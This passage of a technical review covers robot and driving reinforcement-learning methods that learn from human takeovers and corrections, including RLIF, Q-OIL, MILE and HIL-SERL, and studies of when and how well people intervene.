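Designers can also reward progress directly. Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Drive in a Day*, taught a real car to follow a lane by rewarding the distance it covered before the safety driver took control, so a parked car earned nothing. *Res-HIL* (2026) presents a robot-hand method that keeps a reward for completing the task and adds a penalty for the last few steps before a takeover, with the largest penalty on the final step. The method penalizes only the first few takeovers in each attempt, so that the penalties don't outweigh the reward for success.

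In experiments with a half-cheetah, *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) reports that larger penalties for interventions led to safer policies that earned less task reward. At the extreme, a learner trained on penalties alone drifts into doing nothing useful, which *RLVP* (2026) calls the "inaction trap". According to the same paper, penalising a lack of progress doesn't help, because a learner can avoid unproductive steps by taking no steps.

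### Learning to predict takeovers

Three years before RLIF, *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) used takeovers to teach a small wheeled robot to follow sidewalks. A person walked nearby with a remote control and switched off the robot's autonomy (a "disengagement") when it hit something, strayed into a street or driveway, or was about to do either. The person then steered it back onto the sidewalk.

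LaND doesn't copy that steering. It trains a neural network to take a camera image and a planned sequence of headings, and predict the probability of a disengagement at each point in the sequence. While driving, the robot compares thousands of possible sequences and picks the one with the lowest total:

sum of the predicted probabilities + α × (distance from the desired heading)²

It carries out the first action and then plans again. The second term can direct the robot left or right at a junction. The test routes had no junctions, so α was zero and the robot's only goal was to avoid disengagements.

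Using disengagements as the only reward could easily have produced a robot that stayed put. LaND avoids this because it controls only the heading, so the robot keeps moving even though the takeovers don't reward movement. On a narrow sidewalk, almost the only way to keep moving without a disengagement is to follow the sidewalk.

The training data covered 17.4 kilometres and 1,926 disengagements. On 2.3 kilometres of new sidewalk, LaND averaged 87.5 metres between disengagements, compared with 13.4 for behavioural cloning. Kahn and colleagues also tried Kendall and colleagues' reinforcement-learning algorithm, replacing its distance reward with −1 for a disengagement and 0 otherwise. This version averaged only 2 metres. All three methods trained on the same recordings, but LaND used them far better. The low score doesn't show that the reward was useless, since the algorithm normally learns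 by driving and Kahn and colleagues could not reproduce it exactly.

LaND also kept improving with experience. After it trained on its own data from another 1.3 kilometres, its average distance on that stretch rose from 101 to 218 metres.

### When a machine calls for the takeover

RLIF and LaND both need a person who watches all the time and reacts at the right moment. Xue and colleagues' method, agent-gated shared autonomy, trains a second program, the gating agent, to decide when the person should take control. The person drives for a few steps, then says whether the request was justified and whether this stretch went better than the last time they drove. The gating agent learns from these answers when to call for help.

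The learner gets −1 for the step before each handover and 0 for its other steps, as in RLIF. It doesn't train on the person's actions. The person's driving only moves the car to a better place, from which the learner continues. With most robot-gated methods, a handover implies little about what the person thinks of the learner's driving. Here the person rates the requests, so the penalty again depends on human judgement, and the person has time to think about it. People could also approve a request because the car was stuck, which would discourage standing still.

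Xue and colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with students who had little or no experience of it. They added random delays and changes of speed to make the students' control worse. Each method had 20,000 steps of driving:

| | RLIF | Agent-gated shared autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Steps that needed the person's attention | 20,000 | 7,900 |
| Success rate of the trained car | 19% | 40% |
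| Safety cost per test drive | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Participants' anxiety, out of 5 | 4.3 | 2.0 |

The safety cost, which counts collisions and departures from the road, was higher for the agent-gated car, perhaps because it got further along the route before its drive ended. *UniIntervene++* (2026) automates even more of the overseer's job. A learned program decides when to intervene, chooses the corrective actions and returns control, while a person stands by for emergencies.

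## Should corrective actions be copied, preferred or rewarded?

RLIF learns from the takeover itself and gives the overseer's steps a reward of zero. Human-gated DAgger copies the overseer's steering but doesn't learn from the decision to take over. In the corridor run, the two methods treat steps 8 to 10 differently, when the overseer steered the car away from the wall. Newer methods fall between the two. Some compare the overseer's action with the learner's, some store the overseer's action as ordinary experience or give it a bonus reward, and others estimate how far to trust it.

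### Preferring the overseer's action

A takeover can give the learner two actions for the same state. At step 8 the overseer steered hard left, while the learner, which can go on computing actions when a person drives, would have gone straight on. Human-gated DAgger keeps only the hard left. Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, a paper first presented in 2023, keep both. They train a value function to give the human's action a_h a value of +1 and the learner's overridden action a_n a value of −1:

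(Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_n) + 1)²

No task reward stands behind these numbers, which is why the method calls them proxy values. A second loss covers every step, whoever was driving, and ties its value to that of the best action in the next state s′:

(Q(s, a) − γ max Q(s′, a′))²

The usual value update, with the reward removed, spreads the proxy values to unlabelled steps. The learner then picks the action with the highest value.

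The spreading can also raise the value of a mistake. Going straight at step 7 led to a state where the best action is worth about 1, so with γ = 0.9 the second loss moves the value of that mistake toward 0.9. The labels tend to lower it, because the car's position at step 7 looks much like its position at step 8, where going straight is worth −1. The spreading still helped overall. In a driving simulator with human overseers, the trained car succeeded in 86 percent of tests with the second loss and 22 percent without it.

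In the same simulator, Intervention Weighted Regression reached 47 percent and human-gated DAgger 5 percent, although both used more than twice as many human steps. Scores like these depend heavily on the set-up, and human-gated DAgger did far better in the driving experiments with AIM.

Peng and colleagues also found that people supervise a predictable learner better. When they added randomness to the learner's actions in another driving simulator, its success rate fell from 73 to 20 percent. The overseers reported that the car swerved back and forth so often that they struggled to react when it suddenly headed for the roadside.

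Proxy Value Propagation compares actions only in states where the person drove. *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) adds states that the car was about to reach. The method forecasts where the car would go if it repeated its current action, and shows the path to the overseer. If the overseer takes over, it assumes that the overseer's action is better than the learner's in the present state and in each of the next L forecast states. With L = 3, the takeover at step 8 yields one comparison for the car's actual position and three for forecast positions closer to the wall, so the car can learn about those positions without reaching them.

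For a preferred action a⁺ and a rejected action a⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β log π(a⁺ | s) − β log π(a⁻ | s))

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). If β is 1 and the learner gives the hard left a probability of 0.2 and straight on 0.6, the loss is −log 0.25, or 1.39. With the probabilities swapped, it falls to 0.29. Training adds the ordinary cloning loss on the overseer's actions.

The imagined comparisons reuse the action preferred in the present state, which may not suit the later ones. A hard left may be right half a metre from the wall but useless at ten centimetres, where only braking would help. A large L therefore adds many doubtful labels to the data, while a small L leaves out many dangerous states. Cai and colleagues prove a bound on the learner's shortfall that includes both errors. In three test environments, their learner improved faster than one trained with Proxy Value Propagation.

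Neither method uses a task reward, so both can only train an agent to act as the overseer would. Peng and colleagues assume that people always demonstrate the behaviour they want, and report that poor demonstrations damage learning.

### Corrections as ordinary experience

If the system can detect success, it can let the task reward decide whether a correction was any good. HIL-SERL, the system in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024), works this way. It stores demonstrations and corrections in memory and, as *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes, uses them for off-policy reinforcement learning. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *BEE*, explain the arrangement. Every step goes into one memory, a second memory holds extra copies of the corrections, and each training batch draws half its steps from each. The learner fits

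Q(s, a) → r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the task reward and a′ is the action the current policy would take next. The overseer's actions get no special label or bonus, only extra weight through the second memory.

Suppose the corridor car earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far end at step 12, with γ = 0.9. If the learner can already drive steps 9 to 12, the overseer's hard left at step 8 has a value of 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. If the learner would still drive into the wall at step 9, the hard left has no value yet. The correction gains value only as the learner becomes able to reach the far end after it. This protects the learner from bad corrections, since a useless action never acquires value, but it can make learning slow.

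In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) compared HIL-SERL with other methods on a real robot arm. HIL-SERL succeeded in 98 percent of attempts at pressing a bell, 36 percent at pushing a ball and 16 percent at moving a sandbag.

### A bonus for the overseer's steps

In an early experiment, Peng and colleagues tried to speed this up by giving the learner a reward of +1 for each action the overseer took while driving. The policy learned nothing useful, since it could collect the reward by misbehaving until the person took control. They couldn't offset this with a reward of −1 for the overridden action, because the car never carried that action out and nobody knows which state it would have led to.

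The corridor run shows how the problem arises if steps 8, 9 and 10 each earn a bonus of 0.5, γ is 0.9 and the task reward is left out. If the learner expects each bonus to follow the last, step 10 is worth 0.5, step 9 is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and step 8 is worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.95 = 1.355. Going straight at step 7 earned no bonus, but it led to step 8, so its value is 0.9 × 1.355 = 1.22. A gentle left at step 7 would have avoided the takeover but earned nothing, so the learner prefers the mistake of going straight.

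Q-OIL, the method of Teegavarapu and colleagues, keeps the bonus and stops it from spreading. It trains two value functions, which reinforcement-learning papers call critics:

task critic: Q_task(s, a) → r + γQ_task(s′, a′)

bonus critic: Q_bonus(s, a) → r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

Here b is the bonus for a step the overseer drove, and zero for any other step. The bonus critic takes its estimate of the future from the task critic, which has never seen a bonus. Each bonus therefore counts once, at the step that earned it:

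| Step | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value with a single critic | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.36 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Value in the bonus critic | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the task reward restored, the choice at step 7 depends only on which action is more likely to get the car to the end. Beside the wall, the bonus still biases the learner toward the overseer's hard left.

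The policy is trained to choose actions that the bonus critic scores highly. It also copies the overseer a little, through a cloning term with a weight of about 0.1. As takeovers become rare, they make up less of the data and the bonus fades by itself, so a bad correction can mislead the learner early on without holding it back permanently.

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested the separation on a 20-by-20 grid with an unreliable overseer. With a single critic, the bonus spread to every square the learner had visited, and the resulting policy got stuck. With two critics, the values rose steadily toward the goal. In simulated robot tasks, Q-OIL worked about equally well with bonuses from 0.01 to 0.5, while the single-critic version got worse as the bonus grew.

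### How well the bonus works

Teegavarapu and colleagues compared Q-OIL with six other methods on simulated robot arms: HIL-SERL, human-gated DAgger, Sirius, Proxy Value Propagation, RLIF, and a version of Q-OIL with the bonus set to zero, which simply combines cloning and reinforcement learning. Q-OIL learned fastest and reached the highest success rates. The simulated overseer took over when progress stalled and corrected imperfectly. This behaviour was based on the same findings about people that had inspired Q-OIL, so the test may have favoured it.

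The test with real overseers in which RLIF failed to learn is more convincing. Four participants each supervised six methods on two simulated tasks, for 48 runs. The methods were Q-OIL, Q-OIL without its cloning term, and all the rival methods except Sirius and Proxy Value Propagation. Q-OIL again performed best. Human-gated DAgger learned something but relied too much on flawed corrections, and HIL-SERL, like RLIF, failed to learn. Training was limited to 8,000 steps on one task and 12,000 on the other, so RLIF and HIL-SERL might have succeeded with more training.

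The researchers then used Q-OIL to improve a *vision-language-action model*, a large neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They left the model unchanged and trained a small second policy to adjust its actions on two tasks that need two arms:

| Task | Attempts | Cloning plus reinforcement learning | Q-OIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket | 30 | 0% | 50% |
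| Pour coffee beans from a test tube into a beaker | 10 | 30% | 70% |

Both methods usually managed the opening stage, such as picking up the bottle, but differed on the harder stage that followed. Q-OIL also needed less help. On the bottle task, a person controlled 18 percent of its training steps, compared with 25 percent for the other method. The difference in success is large on the bottle task, but on the coffee task it is only seven successes against three.

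Q-OIL's advantage also depends on the overseer's skill. In simulation, its lead was largest with the weakest overseers, while human-gated DAgger was competitive with it when overseers succeeded at the task every time. Copying is therefore a sensible choice if the corrections are nearly perfect.

### Deciding how far to trust a correction

The robotics company Physical Intelligence labels every correction as good, although its researchers know that many are not. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a vision-language-action model that learns from demonstrations, its own attempts and takeovers. A value function predicts how many steps remain until success. If a stretch of actions improves the outlook by more than a set amount, the training data marks it with the words "Advantage: positive", and otherwise with "Advantage: negative". The model learns to produce actions both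 with and without the label I by minimising

−log π(a | s) − α log π(a | I, s)

At run time, the operators give the model the positive label. The model can therefore learn from poor actions without repeating them, because it has learned to associate them with the negative label.

Amin and colleagues give human corrections the positive label whatever the value function predicts. They write that this is reasonable if experts always correct well, but warn that interrupting a robot is disruptive and that even experts correct unevenly. They use takeovers to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it would not discover alone, and leave finer matters such as speed to reinforcement learning. The full method more than doubled the number of completions per hour on some of the hardest tasks. A later system for shop robots, described in *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026), also labels every correction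 positive.

The rule works less well if taking over is difficult. An operator controlling a humanoid robot with a motion-capture suit has to match its posture before doing anything useful, and often hesitates or pulls the hand back first. *ROVE* (2026) reports that human-gated DAgger, which copied all of this, did worse than the policy it started from on both test tasks, and that the robot became hesitant too.

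ROVE therefore splits each takeover into adaptation, when the operator is still getting oriented, and recovery, when the task moves forward again. Ordinary steps get a reward of −1, and the last step of adaptation gets −500. Suppose the overseer in the corridor fumbles at step 8, recovers at steps 9 and 10, and the car finishes at step 12. The total reward from step 9 onward is −3, but from step 8 it is −503 and from step 1 it is −510. The penalty lowers the totals for the drift and the fumble but not for the recovery. Without it, if the rescued run counted as a success, the total from step 7 would be −5, the same as if the learner had finished alone.

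ROVE also estimates values optimistically, because an average over clumsy recoveries would underrate what a robot can do from a given state. If V is the current estimate and V̂ is the outcome in the data, the loss is

w × (V̂ − V)²

with w = τ if the outcome was better than the estimate and 1 − τ if it was worse. Suppose half the recoveries from some state are worth −10 and half −50. The ordinary average is −30, but with τ = 0.9 the estimate settles at −14. Over three rounds of training, success rose from 45 to 80 percent at erasing a whiteboard and from 57 to 87 percent at putting bread in a toaster.

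The evidence for placing the penalty after adaptation is weaker. In one setting, moving the penalty to the start of the takeover reduced success from 65 to 50 percent, but with 20 attempts each, that is a difference of only three successes.

Zhao and colleagues judge a correction by its consistency. Their method, BEE, starts from the action a vision-language-action model proposes, and predicts how a person would change it and how much such changes vary. For an action a with D components, such as joint angles, it measures the distance from the predicted correction â as

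ρ = (1/D) × Σ (aᵢ − âᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where σᵢ is the predicted spread of human corrections to component i. The policy then seeks high task reward while staying close to the model's proposal and keeping ρ below a limit. Suppose an overseer's steering corrections vary by 2 degrees and their speed corrections by 8 km/h. A policy that differs from the predicted correction by 4 in each adds 4 to the sum for steering and only 0.25 for speed. It has to steer much as the overseer does but can choose its own speed.

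In a phone-charging task, the spread of human corrections varied about threefold between joints. With the same amount of robot data, BEE averaged 91 percent success over three real tasks and one simulated task, while RLT, an earlier method that stores corrections alongside the robot's own experience, averaged 58 percent. When Zhao and colleagues trained the policy directly on raw corrections, it did much worse at hanging up a snack packet. However, consistent corrections can still be wrong. If an overseer always oversteered by the same amount, BEE would set a tight limit around the wrong angle.

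OHP-RL asks whether the learner still needs the correction. For each takeover, it compares the values of the overseer's action and of the action the learner would take now, and sets a target for a weight between 0 and 1:

target = σ(Q(s, overseer's action) − Q(s, learner's current action))

A network learns to predict this weight, written g(s), and to keep it near zero in states without takeovers. The policy then minimises its usual reinforcement-learning loss plus a multiple of

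g(s) × (distance to the overseer's action − distance to the rejected action)

The pull weakens as the learner catches up with the overseer, but it doesn't disappear, because equal values give a target of 0.5. With a task reward of at most 1, most targets will lie between about 0.27 and 0.73. This may explain why a version with a constant target of 0.5 also pressed the bell every time, though about half a second more slowly.

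Mo and colleagues report these success rates without human help:

| Method | Press bell | Push ball | Move sandbag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-gated DAgger | 64% | 26% | 12% |
| HIL-SERL | 98% | 36% | 16% |
| Proxy Value Propagation, modified | 100% | 32% | 34% |
| SiLRI | 100% | 46% | 66% |
| OHP-RL | 100% | 70% | 68% |

SiLRI, the method from *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, adds a pull toward the overseer's behaviour, with a strength that varies from state to state. It nearly matched OHP-RL on the sandbag. When the operators only moved the robot out of danger, without bringing it closer to the goal, SiLRI fell to 30 percent and OHP-RL to 52 percent. A rough correction still shows which action was wrong, even if it is a poor example of what to do.

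The results of these experiments also differ from earlier ones on whether a task reward helps. Without it, OHP-RL pressed the bell in only 34 percent of attempts, whereas adding a reward to Proxy Value Propagation slightly lowered its driving success rate. A likely reason for the difference is that the human drivers supplied more than a third of the training steps, enough to show most of the task, and the simulator's reward may not have matched what the drivers wanted.

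### A penalty before and a bonus during

RLIF penalizes the step before a takeover, and Q-OIL rewards the steps during it. The two signals don't conflict, because they apply to different actions in different states. Going straight at step 7 was bad, and steering hard left at step 8 was good given where the car was by then. Expert Intervention Learning already combines both kinds of feedback in its cost function.

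Adding the two rewards together in a single critic would fail, though, because the 1.22 propagated back from the bonuses would outweigh the −1 penalty at step 7 and give the mistake a value of +0.22. The penalty has to go into the task critic, where it spreads to the earlier steps that helped cause the takeover, and the bonus has to stay in the bonus critic. Steps 1 to 7 then have the same values as under RLIF, and steps 8 to 10 are worth 0.5 each. The experiments above did not test this combination.

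### Taking over before the mistake

The penalty assumes that the learner has already done something wrong. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) lets the operator act sooner. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion above the table, and takes over if the plan looks wrong. The robot keeps planning during the takeover. Each plan the operator sees and doesn't accept becomes a rejected chunk A⁻, and the next 30 actions the robot carries out become the preferred chunk A⁺. When the operator hands back control, the plan on display counts as accepted.

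If ℓ(A) is the policy's ordinary imitation loss on a chunk, training minimises

−log σ(β(ℓ(A⁻) − ℓ(A⁺)))

together with the imitation loss on the original demonstrations. On four real tasks, this raised average success from 44 percent with human-gated DAgger to 70 percent. That comparison changes both the timing of the takeovers and the way the policy learns from them, so Jiang and colleagues also varied the two separately. Each figure below comes from 25 attempts after five episodes of corrections:

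| Training method | Takeovers | Pick up banana | Fold towel | Cook carrot | Put lemon in drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | After errors | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Cloning | Before errors | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% |
| Cloning | Mixed | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% |
| Preference | After errors | 48% | 36% | 24% | 16% |
| Preference | Before errors | 56% | 68% | 52% | 40% |
| Preference | Mixed | 16% | 20% | 0% | 12% |

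Early takeovers helped preference learning on every task but gave cloning no consistent advantage. Mixing early and late takeovers gave the best cloning results but ruined preference learning. This may be because a late correction often starts by backing away from an object, while an early one moves toward it. Cloning can imitate both movements. Preference learning also pushes the policy away from whatever the person rejected, so if the person rejects opposite movements in early and late takeovers from similar-looking states, the policy may be left with few movements to favour.

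Early takeovers are also a problem for methods that treat the steps leading up to a takeover as bad. If the corridor overseer had seen the planned path and taken the wheel at step 3, steps 1 and 2 might have been good driving. RLIF would still penalise step 2, Sirius would discard both steps, and Expert Intervention Learning would teach the car to avoid them. The overseer would be disapproving of the plan, so a method needs a record of what the learner was about to do and whether the overseer could see it.

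## When do people take over, and how good are their corrections?

An algorithm that learns from the timing of a takeover has to assume something about how people decide to take over. Researchers need a similar assumption when they test methods in simulation, where a program plays the overseer. The main models differ in what the overseer reacts to:

| Method | When its model overseer takes over |
|---|---|
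| Human-gated DAgger | The state is outside a fixed permitted set |
| Expert Intervention Learning | The state and the learner's action together are outside a fixed good-enough set |
| RLIF | Usually when the learner's action is worse than the overseer's own by more than δ |
| MILE | Usually when the overseer's own action looks clearly better than what they expect the learner to do |

All four overseers judge the present moment, and the first three hold the learner to a fixed standard. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that RLIF's rule may not fully represent real people.

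### An overseer with expectations

Korkmaz and Bıyık designed MILE for a person who has to decide whether to take over before seeing the robot's next action. Someone watching a robot arm speed toward a glass jar may grab the controls because they expect a collision. If the jar is plastic, they have less reason to intervene.

MILE gives the probability of a takeover in state s as

P(takeover | s) = Σ π_h(a | s) × Φ(Q(s, a) − E[Q(s, a′)] − c)

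The sum runs over every action a the person might take, and π_h(a | s) is the probability that they would choose it. The action a′ is what they expect the robot to do, and E averages over their uncertainty about it. The constant c is the effort of taking over. Φ(x) is the chance that a random number from a standard normal distribution falls below x, which makes this a *probit* model.

Suppose the overseer of the corridor car is sure they would steer hard left, which has a value of 2, and c is 1. If they expect the car to go straight on, with a value of 0, the chance of a takeover is Φ(1), or 0.84. If they expect it to turn in time from the same position, with an average value of 1.5, the chance falls to Φ(−0.5), or 0.31.

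MILE works without access to Q because its model assumes that the person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)). The difference in value between two actions is then the difference between their log probabilities. MILE uses the policy it is training in place of π_h, and trains a second network to represent what the person expects. Half of the training loss measures how well the two networks predict whether the person was in control at each step. The other half is an ordinary cloning loss on the corrective actions.

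This makes the steps where the overseer didn't intervene useful for training. At steps 11 and 12 of the corridor run, the first half of the loss lowers the predicted chance of a takeover. One way to do this is to make the policy more likely to choose the action the overseer presumably expected and accepted. During a takeover, the same half of the loss moves the policy away from the expected action. An action doesn't have to count as either good or bad, because the predicted chance of a takeover can take any value between 0 and 1.

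MILE matched or beat human-gated DAgger, Intervention Weighted Regression, Sirius and RLIF on four simulated tasks. But the simulated overseer followed MILE's formula, which gave MILE an advantage. The researchers also tuned c for each task to keep takeovers below 30 percent of steps, so c doesn't measure anyone's effort.

The tests with people are more informative. MILE reached 80 percent success at fitting an octagonal block through a hole with a real robot arm after four rounds of three runs each, while the imitation methods it was compared with barely improved. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted takeovers better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. It also did better than always predicting no takeover, but that standard was easy to beat because people intervened at 30 to 40 percent of steps.

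Korkmaz and Bıyık showed the participants three runs of the starting policy so they would know what to expect from it. They point out that the model assumes people's expectations are accurate and doesn't represent someone who waits to see whether the robot will recover.

### Eight people and a learning robot

Teegavarapu and colleagues tested whether the quality of a single action explains takeovers. Eight people familiar with robot teleoperation each supervised a simulated arm on three manipulation tasks while it learned with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 steps, and people controlled the arm in about 40,000 of them.

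To judge these steps, the researchers trained a reference policy for each task, along with value functions Q* and V*. They first compared the value of the robot's action with that of the reference policy's action in the same state. The ratio was nearly the same in states where people took over as in states where they did not. They then measured progress over k steps:

progress = V*(now) − V*(k steps ago)

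Progress was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for every participant. People tended to step in after the value had levelled off or fallen.

The first measure misses this because each idle action is worth almost as much as the best one. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing, γ is 0.99, and it is 50 steps from the goal. The value is 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.605. If the robot wastes one step, that action is worth 0.599, only one percent less than the best action. After nine wasted steps, the value is still 0.605, whereas a good policy would have raised it to 0.662, and an observer can see that the robot is stuck.

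This finding counts against the assumption that a takeover depends only on the present state and action. A permitted set treats a gripper that has just arrived beside a can the same as one that has hovered there for ten seconds, so RLIF's simulated overseer would have little reason to intervene in either case. RLIF's learning rule can still spread the penalty back to earlier steps, but a learner that receives only the current image must give both situations the same value, because they look identical.

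This finding may partly reflect the participants' instructions, though. According to the study's description of the procedure, participants intervened when they judged the robot unsuccessful or its progress insufficient, and they may have been told to do so.

### Corrections and demonstrations

Teegavarapu and colleagues also measured how good the corrections were. With a single reward at the end, a value of γⁿ means that the goal is n steps away, so they could convert values into steps and compute

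cost of an action = steps to the goal after this action / steps to the goal after the best action

The participants' demonstrations had an average cost of 1.91 and their corrections 3.16, where 1 is ideal. Every participant's demonstrations were better than their corrections. Measured from start to finish, 83 percent of takeovers made slower progress than the reference policy would have, and 30 percent left the robot further from the goal.

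The figure of 3.16 probably exaggerates how clumsy people are. The measure assumes that the best policy chooses every action after the first, so a single bad move should usually add only a few steps. Near the goal, however, even a small delay produces a large ratio. Taking six steps instead of two gives the same ratio as taking 150 instead of 50. Errors in the trained value function could also raise the figure, particularly in the awkward states where people take over. The comparison with demonstrations is more reliable than the figure, but the two sets of states differ because people demonstrate from ordinary starting positions and correct from bad ones.

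Poor corrections harm human-gated DAgger most directly, but they also affect methods that assume only that the person's action is better than the one it replaced. Depending on the participant, the human action had a higher estimated value than the robot's in 52 to 70 percent of corrections. In the rest, Proxy Value Propagation would assign +1 to the human action and −1 to the robot's, even though the human action was no better.

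Corrections also differed from what the robot eventually learned to do. In the states where people had taken over, the final policy preferred actions with higher estimated values than the actions people had chosen. People and the robot both succeeded about 70 to 80 percent of the time, so the researchers think the two often used different solutions, such as grasping an object from the left or from the right. They infer this from the estimated values, which come from a policy that also learned by reinforcement and may favour solutions like the final policy's. If they are right, even a skilled correction can be unhelpful, because a policy that averages a grasp from the left with one from the right may reach straight into the object.

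### A simulated overseer that watches progress

From these data, Teegavarapu and colleagues built a new model of when people take over:

P(takeover) = α, if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ

P(takeover) = β, otherwise

They fitted one set of parameters to all participants and tasks. The best window was k = 9 steps, with δ = −0.158 and α = 0.599. Because δ is negative, a stall alone does not raise the model's predicted chance of a takeover. In the example above, nine idle steps leave the value unchanged, but it would have to fall from 0.605 to below 0.447, as if the goal had moved from 50 steps away to 80. A dropped object might cause such a fall, but hesitation would not. So although the researchers describe the model as detecting stalled progress, the fitted version mostly detects setbacks.

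They tested it on recordings held out from the fitting. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the model predicted:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the human rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| Quality of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Progress over recent steps | 17.5% | 60.6% |

Of the three, progress predicts takeovers best, but more than four in five of the takeovers it predicted did not happen. The model leaves out most of what determines exactly when a person takes over.

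The progress model did much better at predicting which learning methods work with people. The researchers ranked six methods by their final success rate in Q-OIL's test with four human overseers. When the progress model replaced the human overseers, the methods finished in the same order, a rank correlation of 1.0. Neither of the other models produced the same order. Random takeovers made HIL-SERL look better, while takeovers triggered by poor actions favoured human-gated DAgger.

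The perfect score comes from one ranking of six methods, two of which are versions of Q-OIL. HIL-SERL and RLIF both failed to learn with the human overseers, so their order at the bottom may be chance. The tasks also came from the same simulated set as those used to fit the model. Still, the comparison shows that the choice of simulated overseer can change which method ranks first. That weakens the evidence from earlier tests in which the overseer was a program that compared actions, including most tests of RLIF and all tests of AIM.

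### Patience and experience

A larger set of recordings from a real robot arm partly supports the emphasis on progress. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* analyses 3,585 corrections by 120 people, who watched the arm put coloured shapes into matching holes and could push it at any time. The researchers trained a neural network to predict the first push in each attempt from seven features of the motion. This network did better than one given only the motion's efficiency, and the researchers concluded that people react to the whole path so far.

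Removing the distance to the goal improved the predictions for all but the latest corrections. This doesn't necessarily contradict the progress account, because a robot can be far from its goal and still be moving steadily toward it. The efficiency feature measures how much each step lengthens the total path, which is closer to what Teegavarapu and colleagues mean by progress. Removing it generally made the predictions worse.

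Experience affects how long people wait before taking over. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, had 27 people supervise a simulated robot as it explored four tunnels. Each person could help once per tunnel, by setting a point for the robot to drive to. Novices stepped in earlier than people with more experience, who gave the robot time to free itself. One participant described waiting 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall.

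People can wait far longer before taking over than the 15 steps that Sirius and Expert Intervention Learning treat as bad. At the Sirius robot's speed, a wait of 10 to 20 seconds would cover 75 to 150 actions, and both methods would treat most of them as acceptable.

The robot explored about as much ground after the novices' early help as it did alone, while help from the more experienced groups increased the area covered. Novices rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10, close to the experts' 6.8, although only 19 participants gave ratings and five of them were experts. In one tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help. So a takeover is not reliable evidence that the robot needed one, and a learner can't use an overseer's confidence to weight their corrections.

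### Seconds of delay

Even an overseer who wants to act at once needs time. Research on partly automated cars usually measures this time from the moment the car signals the driver to take control. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on such handovers. It cites an analysis of 520 cases from the literature, in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to begin deliberately steering or braking. A car at 50 km/h travels about 38 metres in that time. The means of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. In 1,143 cases reported by vehicle manufacturers, the average was 1.14 seconds.

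An overseer in human-gated learning gets no request, so they need time to notice the problem as well as to respond. In *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* (2022), drivers took 3.98 seconds on average to respond to a request, but the slowest took 16.3 seconds, so no fixed window of blamed steps can suit both.

Drivers also need time to settle in after they take control. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) reports 540 handovers in which drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and press a button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the vehicle. In one case, regaining control took 21.2 seconds. Human-gated DAgger assumes that people drive naturally and well when their control is uninterrupted. If the overseer of a learning car needs as long to settle in, that assumption is false for the first few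 seconds of each correction, and a short correction may consist almost entirely of those seconds.

If the machine asks for help, the person doesn't have to notice the problem first, but the request has to come early enough. In *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025), two production-style warning systems tested on real vehicles alerted the driver about half a second before the car left its lane. But Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake very early requests for false alarms and ignore them.

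### Attention and trust

People who supervise a capable machine may come to trust it too much and miss its mistakes. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, expected to see this when 60 people each supervised a robot arm through 64 attempts at placing a shape. Without help, the arm would have succeeded in 25 percent of attempts for half the participants and 75 percent for the others. The results went the other way:

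| | Poor robot | Good robot |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that people did not correct | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Successful attempts that people corrected anyway | 2.0% | 9.8% |

People also corrected the good robot earlier, unless its movements were deliberately misleading. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the good robot and reacted to any sign of trouble, while they gave the poor robot the benefit of the doubt.

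These results fit the view of MacGlashan and colleagues that people's feedback depends on the learner's current policy. If people also become less patient with a single learner as it improves, Expert Intervention Learning will treat early failures as good examples, and RLIF will later penalise attempts that would have succeeded. The study doesn't show this directly, because each participant saw a robot of only one fixed quality. Participants also believed that the robot was learning from them, which may have made them more patient with the poor one.

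The study also does not rule out that people over-trust machines that rarely fail. Participants missed more necessary corrections in the first half of the session than in the second, so they showed no sign of losing concentration. But a session lasted only about an hour, and people had reason to keep watching because even the good robot would have failed one attempt in four. A safety driver may go for hours without needing to act. Liang and colleagues list long passive monitoring as a cause of fatigue, and *A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* (2025) reports that doing something else during automated driving generally makes people slower to take control. A learner that treats silence as approval gets most of its data from uneventful hours, when the overseer is most likely to have stopped watching.

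## Do edits and interruptions teach language models in the same way?

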